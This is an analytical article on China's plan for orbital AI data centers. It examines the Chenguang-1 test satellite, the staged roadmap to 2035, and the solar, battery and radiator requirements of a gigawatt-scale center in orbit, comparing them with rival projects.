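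That paper instead proposes a single large satellite, in which copper cables half a meter long carry 800 gigabits per second between neighboring panels. The main technical attraction of a centralized design is that a cheap cable replaces a precisely aimed laser. However, the need to dock the modules and keep a very large structure stable offsets the savings on communication. A formation avoids docking, and its operator can replace one satellite at a time, but dozens of satellites have to hold their positions for years without colliding. Google plans its first trial launches for 2027.

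Like Suncatcher, the Beijing plan's "centralized" data centers are best suited to training large models and running those too big for one satellite. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar division, with free-flying satellites in low orbits handling jobs that benefit from being near the user and formations in dawn-dusk orbits handling large-scale computing.

Starcloud, the Nvidia-backed American company whose original idea most resembled the Beijing plan, seems to have moved away from that idea. In late 2025 it was aiming for a single five-gigawatt data center tens of square kilometers in area, according to Yang and Wang. By July 2026, newspace.im listed the company as having switched to a planned constellation of 88,000 satellites. Starcloud may have had regulatory or commercial reasons for the change, and it may still want to build large structures later. SpaceX and Google also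 plan to use satellites that stay separate, so the Beijing institute's best-known competitors are trying to avoid the in-orbit assembly that its plan relies on.

### Satellites that process their own data

China's Three-Body constellation has a more modest purpose. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, and GuoXing Aerospace launched its first 12 satellites in May 2025. Each can perform up to 744 trillion operations per second, and together they reach 5 quadrillion (5 POPS), according to Huxiu. Chenguang-1's stated speed is five times that of all 12 combined, but Huxiu doesn't give the numerical precision used for Three-Body's figures, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

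The satellites are useful because they are close to the source of the data. Two of them carry X-ray detectors that look for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant explosions. An onboard model sorts the signals and sends down only the results. For some tasks, this cuts the daily transmission from hundreds of megabytes to tens of kilobytes and the processing time from hours to seconds. By February 2026, the team had linked six of the satellites and was managing their computing, storage and network connections as a single system.

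Huanqiu reports that Wang Jian, who heads Zhejiang Lab, has said the aim is to use space data that was previously out of reach, not simply to move ground data centers into space. He wants about a thousand satellites so that one passes over any point on Earth every three minutes. Spreading the computers around the planet helps with this, whereas a gigawatt center in one place would be of little use for most of the images. But Wang expects the network to eventually rival ground data centers in scale, so the two approaches may not stay separate.

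China Daily (2025) gives the target for the full constellation as 1,000 POPS, which is one quintillion operations per second. Xinhua's article on Chinese tech firms gives 100 quintillion, a hundred times as much. This looks like another translation error, because the Chinese for a quintillion (百亿亿) begins with the character for "hundred".

So Three-Body's target for its complete constellation is the same as the Beijing plan's first-stage target. Like Three-Body, the institute intends to start with data that satellites collect in orbit. Liu Guang, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told Beijing Daily that many satellites now lose data because they can't send it down in time. A satellite like Chenguang-1 could process some of that data without needing a gigawatt of power.

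## The three stages to 2035 and what the first satellite has shown

The Beijing plan starts with the kind of work that Three-Body already does, then takes on harder work in two later stages. Zhang Shancong set out all three stages at the November 2025 meeting. The table is based on Shanghai Securities News, except for two 2030 targets that come from other accounts.

| Years | Technical task | Target | Intended use |
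|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | Develop power and cooling technology, fly test satellites, build a first constellation | 200 kW and 1,000 POPS | Processing data gathered in space |
| 2028–2030 | Develop in-orbit assembly, cut costs, build a second constellation | 400,000 PFLOPS, more likely POPS (Tang); costs comparable to those on the ground (Yang and Wang) | Processing data sent up from the ground |
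| 2031–2035 | Mass-produce satellites, launch them and dock them together | More than 1 GW | Space as a main site of computing |

The accounts largely agree on the dates and the order of work. Communication World gives the same power and computing figures for the first stage, though its English text translates "space data, space computing" as "day to day calculation" because 天 can mean "sky" or "day". Tang's article first gives a five-year timeframe for building the institute's computing center, then gives 2035 as the completion date. The five years presumably refer to the second constellation.

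The sources differ more on the cost target for 2028 to 2030. Yang and Wang want computing in orbit to become comparable in cost to data centers on the ground, and Seibo says it should "approach cost parity". Shanghai Securities News mentions only lower construction and operating costs. The institute could meet that weaker goal by building its second constellation more cheaply than its first, even if both cost far more than a data center on the ground.

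The goal for 2035, "天基主算", roughly means "computing mainly in space". A single one-gigawatt center would be far too small to become China's main site of computing. Shanghai Securities News says the finished center would "support" this future, wording that allows for a much later date.

### The steepest part of the schedule

The roadmap puts mass production after 2031, but the fastest growth would have to come before then. Nobody has published a power target for 2030, but at the first stage's ratio of 5 POPS per kilowatt, 400,000 POPS would take about 80 megawatts. Power capacity would have to grow 400-fold in three years, from 200 kilowatts to 80 megawatts, and about 12-fold in the next five years to reach a gigawatt.

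Better chips would reduce the power needed, but even if computing per kilowatt quadrupled by 2030, the second constellation would need about 20 megawatts. That is a hundred times the power of the first constellation, and it would take more than 3,000 satellites of Chenguang-1's size to supply it. Unless the satellites become much larger, the institute will need something close to mass production before 2030.

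Outsiders can check some of this progress. Radars track satellites of this size, so anyone can count them and confirm their orbits. Photographs of the solar arrays would give a rough upper limit on power. Computing speed is harder to judge from the ground, but a customer with access to a satellite could run a standard test and publish the result. Costs are even harder to judge, because a low price might only reflect a subsidy. The roadmap's "breakthroughs" in key technologies have no agreed definition, so the institute can decide when it has achieved them.

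### Chenguang-1's design

Chenguang-1 weighs about 400 kilograms. Its main job is to test new power and cooling technology for orbital data centers, according to Beijing Daily. It also carries a commercial server and a small camera, so it can photograph the Earth and process the pictures itself. Before the launch, Zhang told Xinhua, "Its scale is modest, but we are taking this first small step."

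The solar array concentrates sunlight. Arrays of this type use mirrors or lenses to focus light from a large area onto a smaller area of cells. The design needs fewer expensive cells, but the satellite has to point at the Sun more accurately. The published accounts don't give the array's area or how strongly it concentrates the light.

The satellite distributes power at 270 volts. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the wiring loses less energy. Six kilowatts requires about 22 amperes at 270 volts and about 214 amperes at 28 volts, a common choice for small satellites. At 28 volts, the same wires would lose more than 90 times as much energy as heat. A gigawatt-scale center would need far more than 270 volts, so it makes sense to gain experience with higher voltages early.

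Zhang told Beijing News that no other spacecraft in orbit has such a high voltage on its main power line. DoNews' *我国首次实现400V母线新体制电源系统在轨应用* (2026), a machine-written news item, reports that a 400-volt system had finished its tests in orbit that same July aboard the cargo ship Tianzhou-10. If the item is right, Chenguang-1 wasn't the first to try such voltages in orbit. Zhang's claim could still be true of complete spacecraft, because the system on Tianzhou-10 was an experiment and not necessarily the ship's own power supply.

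For cooling, the satellite has a large, flexible radiator based on graphene, a form of carbon that conducts heat very well. Zhang says it can shed 500 watts per square meter. At that rate, shedding 6 kilowatts would take 12 square meters, about the area of a parking space.

The figure of 500 watts is less impressive than it sounds, because it is at the top of the range the Nanyang team calculated for an ordinary radiator at 40 to 50 degrees Celsius. Any radiator sheds more heat when it runs hotter, so the figure shows little about the material's quality without the temperature. Graphene's advantages would be that it spreads heat well for its weight and that a flexible panel can fold up for launch. To judge those, engineers would need to know how much the radiator weighs and how much cooler its outer edge is than the part next to the server.

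The figure of 25,000 TOPS is probably also a rating, not a measurement. Shanghai Securities News writes that the server "can reach" (可达) this speed at INT4. A chip's rated speed assumes that all its arithmetic units are always busy, which rarely happens in real programs because the chip has to wait for data from memory. None of the reports on the launch or the tests names the chips, so outsiders can't look up how they perform with ordinary software.

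### A launch several months late

In late November 2025, Xinhua reported that the institute had finished developing Chenguang-1 and would launch it by the end of the year or early in 2026. In June 2026, Shanghai Securities News still expected a launch in the first half of the year. The satellite launched on July 24, about eight months after Xinhua's report.

None of these reports explains the delay. It may be partly because the satellite shared its rocket. Sharing can save a small satellite's owner money, but the launch has to wait until the rocket and all the other payloads are ready. A few months' delay is common for a first satellite and would not matter much in a plan that runs to 2035, but it matters more for the first stage, which had only 17 months left when Chenguang-1 reached orbit.

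Chenguang-1 flew with four other satellites, which Fu lists as a Zhejiang Lab computing satellite, an infrared imaging satellite that runs several large AI models, a weather satellite and a satellite that looks for space debris. The Zhejiang Lab satellite carries chips from the Chinese company MetaX (沐曦), a data router and a laser terminal, according to Yicai, and is part of the work on Three-Body. The launch therefore also added to the constellation of one of the Beijing plan's main Chinese competitors.

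### Four months of tests

By November 27, Chenguang-1 had spent 126 days in orbit. The institute announced that day that it had tested the satellite's basic systems, power supply, computing and cooling, and that the satellite was running stably. The institute had also tried four specialist AI models and two general ones, carried out both inference (running a finished model) and training, and tested communication between the satellite and a network on the ground.

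Beijing News names three of the users behind this work: the China Mobile Research Institute, the Xi'an company Zhongke Tianta (中科天塔), and a Changsha research institute called Tianyi (天仪). The last appears to be part of Spacety, which built the satellite and uses the same Chinese name. China Mobile's interest predates the satellite. When the plan came out in 2025, Liu Liang of its research institute told Yang and Wang how computing in orbit could help with weather forecasts, farming and transport. These early users are better evidence that the server works than that it has a market, because a builder has good reasons to test its own satellite and the reports don't say whether any of the three paid.

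The computing results were not a first. GuoXing Aerospace had announced its Qwen3 test six months before Chenguang-1 flew, and its executive vice president, Wang Yabo, called it the first general-purpose large model on a working constellation, according to China Daily. Three-Body's satellites also carried a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) by late 2025. Training in orbit could be more unusual, but "training" can mean anything from slightly adjusting an existing model to building a new one from scratch. The reports don't give the model's size or the length of the training run.

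Chenguang-1 stands out because it is meant to power and cool a data center server in orbit. Even if the models it has run are ordinary, it could be a valuable test if its power and cooling systems can keep all eight cards busy for long periods.

### Opening the satellite to outside users

Since November 27, universities, research institutes and companies have been able to apply to use Chenguang-1. Zhang's institute offers them computing, power, cooling and satellite control, Beijing Youth Daily reported. Users can train and run models or test their own equipment. Nobody can add hardware after launch, so the equipment tests must involve either software or something already on board. The institute hopes this use will reveal problems it can fix in the next satellite.

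Some figures from the same meeting are easy to misread as results of Chenguang-1 alone. Cai Yongxiang, the city official who spoke about the state of the work, said that Beijing's two platforms for testing computing in orbit have run ten models and opened their services to more than 100 users. Chenguang-1 has run six models, apparently six of those ten. The other platform is presumably the cloud of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Xinhua reported that the university's cloud had more than 100 users three months before Chenguang-1 opened to the public, so the cloud could account for nearly all of Cai's total.

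The institute also released the first version of SUICE, an AI model for interpreting satellite images. Companies usually train a separate model for each task, such as counting ships or spotting new buildings, and each one requires many hand-labeled images. SUICE instead adds knowledge of satellite images to a general language model. An added component routes requests that need this knowledge to specialized parts of the model, which can still hold a conversation. A user could then ask in ordinary language how a district has changed.

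SUICE would suit the first stage's goal of processing satellite images in orbit. Zhang says it outperforms similar methods on several standard tests, but the articles about the meeting don't report the scores or whether it has run on Chenguang-1. For now, the institute can offer it as a product with or without a data center in orbit.

### The measurements that are missing

In July, Beijing Daily reported that the institute would publish its test results at a suitable time. The November announcement confirmed that the tests were complete but did not include the data. The most recent account, a People's Daily article of December 5, adds no measurements. No one has published the temperatures of the chips or the radiator, the amount of electricity the array has produced, or the server's uptime (the share of time it has been available). "Running stably" could describe a server that works around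 the clock or one that the operators switch on for a few minutes a day.

Without this data, it is unclear from the announcement whether the satellite can sustain the power it is known for. Companies often keep such data private, and there is no sign that anything has gone wrong.

Zhang describes the 6 kilowatts as peak power. A satellite can draw on its battery to briefly use more power than its solar array produces. At 30% efficiency, an array would need about 15 square meters facing the sun to generate 6 kilowatts continuously. If the array produces only half that much power, the server can run at full power only part of the time. That would be acceptable for a test satellite, but it would double the number of satellites needed for a given amount of continuous power.

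A short test is also weak evidence about cooling, because the satellite's own mass absorbs heat. A server running at 6 kilowatts for ten minutes would produce 3.6 million joules of heat. If the radiator shed none of it, and the satellite were 400 kilograms of solid aluminum that warmed evenly, its temperature would rise by only about 10 degrees. The chips would actually get much hotter than the rest of the satellite, but a satellite with a radiator that was far too small could still pass a ten-minute test if the heat moved away from the chips quickly enough. A run of many hours at full power would be much better evidence, because by then the temperature would have stopped rising and the radiator would have to shed heat as fast as the server produced it.

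The season may have made the tests easier too. A satellite in this orbit passes through the Earth's shadow on each circuit for two to three months a year, around one of the solstices. Whichever solstice that is for Chenguang-1, the satellite was in unbroken sunlight from August to mid-November, so most of the testing took place without the changes in temperature and power that eclipses cause. A full year of operation would be more informative because it would include them.

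DoNews makes a much stronger claim than the institute. Its item on the November meeting, also machine-written, says the satellite confirmed that a centralized data center in the 100-kilowatt class is feasible. The item is right about the number of models and the computing speed, which match Beijing News, but the 100-kilowatt claim does not appear in the accounts by Beijing News, Beijing Youth Daily, Shanghai Securities News or the People's Daily. The software may have garbled the first stage's target of 200 kilowatts.

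### From 6 kilowatts to 200

It would take about 33 satellites like Chenguang-1 to supply the 200 kilowatts that the plan sets for the end of 2027, and 40 to supply the 1,000 POPS. With chips that did 20% more computing per watt, about 33 satellites would meet both targets. Forty satellites would be a small constellation by current standards. Together they would weigh 16 tonnes, about as much as Kinetica-1 rockets had put into orbit in their first fifteen flights.

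The institute could also build fewer, larger satellites. Five of about 40 kilowatts each would be enough, and engineers would learn more from them about a gigawatt-scale center than from 33 copies of the first satellite. But each would need nearly seven times as much power and cooling as Chenguang-1. The institute has not said how large its second-generation satellite will be, so it is unclear which approach it prefers.

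Even the full 200 kilowatts would be only a five-thousandth of a gigawatt, which would take about 167,000 satellites like Chenguang-1.

### How much one satellite can prove

Zhang calls Chenguang-1 a standard module. If he means this literally, each module would have its own solar array, server and radiator, and the builders would increase capacity by adding modules. We would then learn quite a lot from a successful test, because a design that kept one server cool for a year could cool a second one in the same way, provided the two satellites stayed far enough apart.

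Once the modules dock, a radiator that faces another warm radiator absorbs some of its heat, and a solar array can fall into a neighbor's shadow. The builders would also have to carry power and data across the joints and keep the whole structure pointed at the Sun. Chenguang-1 can't test any of this because it has nothing to dock with. It has a laser terminal, but the accounts of its tests mention communication with the ground, not a link to another satellite. By contrast, Zhejiang Lab treats linking satellites as one of Three-Body's three basic tasks, along with putting computers and AI models into orbit, according to EHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026).

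A single 100-kilowatt satellite would be less ambitious than a docked data center, but it would still take more than scaling up Chenguang-1. At 270 volts it would have to carry about 370 amperes, so the designers would need heavier wiring or a higher voltage. Its radiator would have to be about 17 times as large. If a sheet of film carries heat outward by conduction alone and sheds it evenly along its length, doubling that length quadruples the temperature difference between the hot end and the cold end. At some size the designers would have to use thicker film, more connections to the heat source or pipes carrying pumped liquid. Success at 6 kilowatts would give them measurements to start from, but it wouldn't show that the larger design works.

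Reliability is the hardest thing to learn from one satellite. If all eight cards had worked without a failure for the 126 days before the November meeting, which the institute has not claimed, they would have run for a total of about 2.8 card-years. When no failures occur, the standard upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is three divided by the time observed, which here is about 1.1 failures per card per year. A perfect record so far would therefore be compatible with a design in which most cards fail within a year.

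That failure rate might be tolerable for an eight-card test satellite, but in a center with a million cards it would mean about 3,000 failures a day. The true rate is probably much lower, since chips on the ground fail far less often, but radiation and repeated heating and cooling could make cards in orbit less reliable. The institute needs many more cards in orbit, or several years of operation, to measure the true rate.

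Other operators have shown that computers can survive for years in orbit. Zhongke Tiansuan's (中科天算) Aurora 1000 computer had run for more than 1,000 days aboard a Jilin-1 satellite by December 2025, Xinhua reported. The company uses backup components and error correction to deal with radiation damage in industrial-grade chips. But it planned to fly a high-performance GPU only on its next model, so the Aurora 1000's record is limited evidence about how a server with eight high-power AI cards would fare.

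### The 2027 tasks and the first deadline

At the November 2026 meeting, Zhang said that in 2027 the institute and the consortium would speed up work on a second-generation test satellite. They would also develop technologies for power, cooling and in-orbit assembly, run more tests in orbit, and move from technical trials to "small-scale demonstration". Assembly was due to become a priority in 2028, so the institute is starting that work slightly early.

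A year earlier, Zhang had said the first constellation would have 200 kilowatts and 1,000 POPS by the end of 2027. The articles on the 2026 meeting don't repeat either figure or mention completing a constellation in 2027. They don't give a launch date for the second satellite, and "speeding up development" does not necessarily mean launching it that year. Yang and Wang had also reported that the first stage would include several computing satellites and satellites to relay data. With thirteen months left before the end of 2027, the project had launched one computing satellite, and the articles don't mention any relay satellites.

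To meet the target with satellites like Chenguang-1, the institute would have to launch about 39 more in those thirteen months, or three a month. Chenguang-1 took two years from approval to launch. A second satellite should be quicker, because the engineers can reuse much of the design and may already have started work. Even so, launching a few second-generation satellites in 2027 would be a good result, and together they would reach 200 kilowatts only if they were far more powerful than Chenguang-1.

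SpaceX expanded this fast with Starlink, launching two test satellites in February 2018 and sixty more in a single launch fifteen months later, but it had its own rockets and was building its own satellite factory. Shanghai Securities News reports that the institute signed strategic cooperation agreements at the 2026 meeting, but neither that newspaper nor the others mention an order for dozens of satellites or a contract to launch them. Without those, the first constellation is very unlikely to reach its planned size by the end of 2027.

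A delay of a year or two would not by itself rule out a gigawatt by 2035, but it would leave less time for the second stage, in which capacity already has to grow at least a hundredfold in three years. The institute could respond by moving the 2030 target, or by starting to build the second constellation before it has learned much from the first. A published launch date and power rating for a second-generation satellite would make it easier to tell which is more likely.

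## Sunlight and cooling at the scale of a gigawatt

The Sun supplies enough power for a gigawatt of computing in orbit, and a large enough radiator can shed the heat, but Zhang's premises understate the difficulty of both. A gigawatt requires at least 2.5 square kilometers of solar array and, on most engineers' assumptions, one to three square kilometers of radiator. Accounts of the plan don't give either area.

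### Eclipses in a dawn-dusk orbit

Around one solstice, a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at 750 kilometers passes through the Earth's shadow on part of each orbit. This happens because two tilts add up to about 31.8 degrees at that time of year. The Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4 degrees, and the orbit must be tilted another 8.4 degrees from the poles for the Earth's equatorial bulge to turn it at the right rate.

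The Earth's shadow is close to a cylinder with the same radius as the Earth, 6,378 kilometers. The orbit's radius is 7,128 kilometers, but because the orbit is tilted, its farthest point on the night side is only 7,128 × cos 31.8° ≈ 6,060 kilometers from the shadow's center line. A satellite there is about 320 kilometers inside the shadow's edge.

Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, give the standard formula for the share of each orbit that a satellite spends in the dark:

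f = (1/π) × arccos(√(1 − c²) / cos β)

Here c is the Earth's radius divided by the orbit's radius, and β is the angle between the Sun and the plane of the orbit. At 750 kilometers, c is 0.895 and β falls to about 58.2 degrees at the solstice. The share of the orbit in shadow is then 0.178, or 17.8 minutes of a 99.8-minute orbit.

For PROBA-2, a European solar observatory at 725 kilometers, the formula predicts eclipses of up to 18.3 minutes on 80 days a year, close to the operators' report of up to 18 minutes on about 80 days. A data center at 750 kilometers would have eclipses on about 78 days a year, for a total of roughly 270 hours in shadow, so Zhang's "nearly continuous" sunlight means about 97% of the time.

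A higher orbit would avoid the problem, but only above about 1,400 kilometers, where the inner radiation belt is much harsher on electronics. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) puts its satellites at 1,600 kilometers. Even behind 20 millimeters of water and aluminum, their electronics would receive about seven times the yearly dose that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated for Google's satellites at 650 kilometers.

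### Batteries or pauses

A gigawatt center needs about 300 megawatt-hours of stored energy to run at full power through the longest eclipse. The batteries have to be larger than that, because draining them completely wears them out and they lose capacity with age. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, suggests using at most 80% of a battery's capacity and allowing for a 20% loss over its life. On those figures, the center would launch with about 460 megawatt-hours of batteries, as much as a large grid battery on the ground. They would add a modest two or three kilograms per kilowatt to the satellites' mass.

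The solar array also has to recharge the batteries while it runs the servers. In the worst weeks, satellites are in sunlight for 82% of each orbit. If the batteries lose 10% of the energy that passes through them, the array must produce about 24% more power than the servers and other equipment use.

Several studies leave out eclipses or the batteries needed to get through them. NSDPI concluded that constant sunlight removes the need for large batteries, which is fair only in comparison with ordinary low orbits. Turyshev's main worked example has no batteries at all. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* assumes no eclipses at 1,000 kilometers, but Cooper and Nikas find 56 days with eclipses of up to 13 minutes at that altitude.

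The alternative is to stop work while the center is in Earth's shadow. This would reduce its computing by about 3% over a year, but by nearly 18% in the worst weeks. An operator that trains models could save its progress and resume 18 minutes later, while one that answers users' questions would need spare capacity elsewhere. The chips would also cool and reheat about 1,100 times a year, which strains solder joints.

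A constellation handles eclipses better than one large structure. Satellites spread evenly around the orbit enter the shadow at different times, so less than a fifth of them are dark at once. A docked gigawatt center would go entirely dark 14 times a day. If the institute eventually builds several centers, it could divide them between two dawn-dusk orbits with eclipses in different seasons. Satellites that cross the equator northward at dawn pass through the shadow around the December solstice, and those that cross it northward at dusk do so around the June solstice.

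### The size of the solar array

Sunlight near the Earth carries 1,361 watts per square meter. Solar cells that convert 30% of it produce about 408 watts per square meter, so a gigawatt takes 2.45 square kilometers of cells, a square nearly 1.6 kilometers on a side. The table adds Turyshev's allowances one at a time.

| Allowance | Array area for 1 GW |
|---|---|
| None: 30% efficiency, perfect conditions | 2.45 km² |
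| Gaps between cells, warm cells, imperfect pointing (300 W/m² instead of 408) | 3.33 km² |
| Aging: 85% of the original output at the end of the array's life | 3.92 km² |
| 8% lost in wiring and converters | 4.26 km² |
| Recharging batteries, with sunlight 95% of the time | 4.51 km² |
| 25% more power for cooling, radios and other equipment | 5.64 km² |

The last row applies only if the gigawatt is power that reaches the servers. If it is the whole center's consumption, the array needs about 4.5 square kilometers. Turyshev's 95% is also too high for the worst weeks at 750 kilometers, when the array gets sunlight for only 82% of each orbit. The last row's area then rises to about 6.6 square kilometers, unless the center slows down during those weeks.

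Solar cells age because protons and electrons knock atoms out of place in the crystal, and the defects trap charges that would otherwise become current. In the cost model in NSDPI's report, cells lose 2.5% of their output a year, which would leave 88% of their original power after five years and 78% after ten. Heat also makes them less efficient. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* estimates that the efficiency of good space cells would fall from 31% to 27% when they run at 87 degrees Celsius.

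The claim that panels in orbit can be eight times as productive as those on the ground is about right for an average site. A square meter facing the Sun at 750 kilometers receives about 11,600 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year. At many mid-latitude sites, a tilted panel receives around 1,500, so the ratio is nearly eight. In a sunny desert, where a panel may receive 2,200, the ratio is closer to five. Many of the best solar sites on Earth are deserts, so the lower ratio is the fairer comparison for a company choosing where to build.

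The International Space Station has the largest solar arrays ever assembled in orbit. Its eight original wings, each about 35 by 12 meters, could produce around 240 kilowatts in sunlight. A gigawatt is more than 4,000 times as much. Each of the station's newer roll-out arrays produces 28 kilowatts, so a gigawatt center would need about 36,000 of them.

### What concentrating cells gain and cost

Chenguang-1's concentrating array would do little to shrink these areas, because the mirrors or lenses still have to catch all the sunlight. But if the optics concentrate light tenfold, 2.45 square kilometers of collecting area needs only about a quarter of a square kilometer of cells. Engineers can also more easily use thicker protective glass over a small cell, and cells become slightly more efficient in brighter light if they stay cool.

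Keeping the cells cool is harder, though. A cell under tenfold sunlight receives about 13.6 kilowatts per square meter and turns about 9.5 of that into heat. The heat has to spread from the small cell to a much larger surface before it can radiate away.

Concentrators also need much more accurate pointing than flat panels. A flat panel that is 6 degrees off loses only about 0.5% of its output. Even in theory, a concentrator that focuses light tenfold onto a strip can accept light only from within about 6 degrees of straight ahead, and beyond that most of the light misses the cells. One satellite can hold that angle easily, but a docked structure more than a kilometer wide will flex, so each section may need to steer itself.

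Earlier missions that concentrated sunlight onto solar cells had mixed results. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, launched in 1998, ran for three years on an array whose lenses concentrated sunlight about sevenfold. Boeing's first 702 communications satellites, which used mirrors beside the cells, lost power faster than planned when their mirrors fogged. A few years of measurements from Chenguang-1 would be useful because fogging takes time to appear.

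### Why cold surroundings do not cool hardware quickly

The surroundings in orbit are at minus 270 degrees Celsius, but this makes very little difference to cooling. Zhang's team and NTU (2025), a Singapore university that promotes orbital data centers, both cite the temperature as an advantage.

Hardware in orbit has no air to carry heat away, so it can only radiate it, and the amount depends almost entirely on the hardware's own temperature. *Space-CIM* (Mugdho, Hasan and Wang, 2026) assumes surroundings at -133°C instead of -270°C, which reduces the heat shed by a radiator at 85°C by only about 2%.

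The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits, and it reaches about 0.9 for good coatings.

At 300 kelvins (27 degrees Celsius), a square meter of surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 413 watts. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square meter of panel emits 827 watts, and radiating a gigawatt takes 1.21 square kilometers of panel. At 330 kelvins, the area falls to 0.83 square kilometers.

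Those are minimum areas, because a radiator also absorbs heat. Turyshev assumes that each square meter of surface absorbs 150 watts from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the spacecraft, and that nearby equipment blocks 15% of its view of space. The last column below includes both corrections for both faces of a panel.

| Radiator temperature | Panel area for 1 GW of heat, ideal | With Turyshev's corrections |
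|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 1.21 km² | 2.48 km² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 0.83 km² | 1.37 km² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 0.65 km² | 1.00 km² |
| 370 K (97°C) | 0.52 km² | 0.75 km² |

The corrections double the area of a cool radiator but increase that of a hot one by less than half. The heat a radiator absorbs depends on where it points. A panel that stays edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth absorbs only about 50 watts per square meter, from the Earth's infrared radiation. One that faces the Sun absorbs about 270 watts per square meter on that side, even with a coating that reflects 80% of the light. A dawn-dusk orbit keeps the Sun on roughly the same side of the satellite, so designers can hold the radiator edge-on to the Sun by setting it at right angles to the solar array.

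### Hotter chips and smaller radiators

Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a 10% hotter radiator sheds 46% more heat. Running everything hotter would therefore allow a smaller radiator, but the chip limits how hot the system can run. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chip is always hotter than the radiator that cools it, and the temperature drops at each step between them.

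With Turyshev's radiator at 77 degrees, there isn't much room for those drops. Mugdho and colleagues put the safe limits at 95 degrees for a GPU's core and 85 degrees for the memory stacked beside it, so the memory can be at most 8 degrees hotter than the radiator. If the memory gets too hot, it has to refresh its contents more often, which at 85 degrees cuts its useful speed to about 73%.

Hot chips also waste electricity, because more current leaks through transistors that are switched off. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* estimates the effect by extrapolating from published figures for Nvidia's Rubin GPU. With coolant at 60 degrees instead of 45, the chip runs 14% slower and uses 29% more energy per token. An ideal radiator sheds only 20% more heat at the higher temperature, so it would have to be slightly larger to support the same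 number of tokens. With Turyshev's corrections it would be about the same size, but the solar array would still need to be 29% larger.

If these estimates are right, making the radiator hotter stops helping at around 45 to 60 degrees with this kind of chip. A center could still meet a one-gigawatt target with a small, hot radiator, but it would do less computing with the same power.

Running hot also leaves less time to react when something fails. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a 25-kilogram server module that draws 5 kilowatts and suddenly loses its cooling. The module warms by 0.4 degrees a second, so a 25-degree safety margin lasts about a minute. A ground controller could easily be out of contact for longer than that, so the module has to cut its own power.

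### From the chip to the panel

Heat leaves a chip through its package and enters a cold plate, a piece of metal pressed against it. From there it has to reach a surface hundreds or thousands of times larger. Engineers have three main ways to move it:

- A solid sheet conducts heat without moving parts, but only over short distances.
- A heat pipe or vapor chamber holds a little liquid, which evaporates at the hot end, condenses at the cold end and seeps back through a wick. A vapor chamber can spread heat over about a meter with a drop of only a few degrees.
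- A pumped loop circulates liquid and can carry heat as far as its pipes reach, but pumps fail and pipes leak. The space station's loops, filled with ammonia, have leaked more than once.

Google's team prefers passive cooling methods because they are more reliable. It lists cooling among the problems it still has to test in orbit.

If pumped water carried away a gigawatt of heat and warmed by 10°C as it passed the chips, it would have to flow at about 24 tonnes a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The builders would divide this flow among thousands of separate loops, partly because small meteoroids and debris will puncture some of them. At a pressure drop of one bar, pumps that are 50% efficient would use about 5 megawatts, or 0.5% of the gigawatt. Keeping that many loops working for years without repair would be a bigger problem than powering the pumps.

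### What flexible graphene panels are meant to improve

Graphene can keep the outer parts of a panel nearly as warm as the part next to the heat source. It can't make a surface radiate more than the Stefan-Boltzmann law allows. Ordinary coatings already have an emissivity of about 0.9, so a perfect coating would shed only 11% more heat.

Zhang's figure for the heat shed by Chenguang-1's radiator is 500 watts per square meter. At that rate, a half-millimeter film of good graphite or graphene, which conducts about 1,500 watts per meter per kelvin, can extend 17 centimeters from the heat source before its outer edge is more than 10 degrees cooler than its inner edge. Aluminum alloy conducts about 200, so a sheet of the same thickness can extend only 6 centimeters. An aluminum sheet thick enough to reach 17 centimeters would weigh about ten times as much as the film.

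A saving that large would be valuable, but 17 centimeters is still short. A large graphene panel would need heat pipes or tubes of liquid about every 30 centimeters, and those are harder to fold or roll up than the film. The closest published design, the tether-based one, pumps water through thin aluminum tubes with graphite fins. Its 2-by-3-meter panel sheds 2 kilowatts while keeping the electronics at about 80 degrees.

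Zhang's 500 watts per square meter is also ambiguous because he doesn't say whether it counts one face of the panel or both. With an emissivity of 0.9 and no absorbed heat, a panel would radiate that much at about 41 degrees Celsius from one face, or at about minus 9 degrees from both. If the figure counts both faces of a panel at 41 degrees, it is half of what the panel could radiate if it absorbed no heat. Either way, radiating a gigawatt at that rate would take two square kilometers of panel.

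### Why engineers disagree about cooling

Engineers use the same physics but disagree about whether cooling is solvable or a severe limit, mainly because they assume different temperatures and spacecraft sizes.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) is one of the more optimistic studies. Based on Elon Musk's statement that GPUs are designed to operate at 370 kelvins, it calculates that a 40-kilowatt Starlink satellite would need 19 square meters of two-sided radiator. Photographs suggest the real radiators are two to three times smaller, and the study concludes that passive cooling could plausibly work up to 100 kilowatts per satellite.

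The conclusion is reasonable, but the calculation is weak support for it. It assumes the radiator is as hot as the chip and ignores absorbed heat. The radiators in the photographs may also be small only because the satellite uses less power, since Google's team estimated 28 kilowatts for the same model. Turyshev's stricter assumptions give better support for a similar conclusion. Under them, 100 kilowatts of heat would take about 100 square meters of panel, or 10 meters by 10, which is large for a satellite but not outlandish.

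Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* also calls cooling "more tractable than commonly assumed". That assessment relies on carbon-fiber radiators that would shed 13 to 28 times as much heat per kilogram as the space station's. Nobody has deployed such radiators at the size an orbital data center needs.

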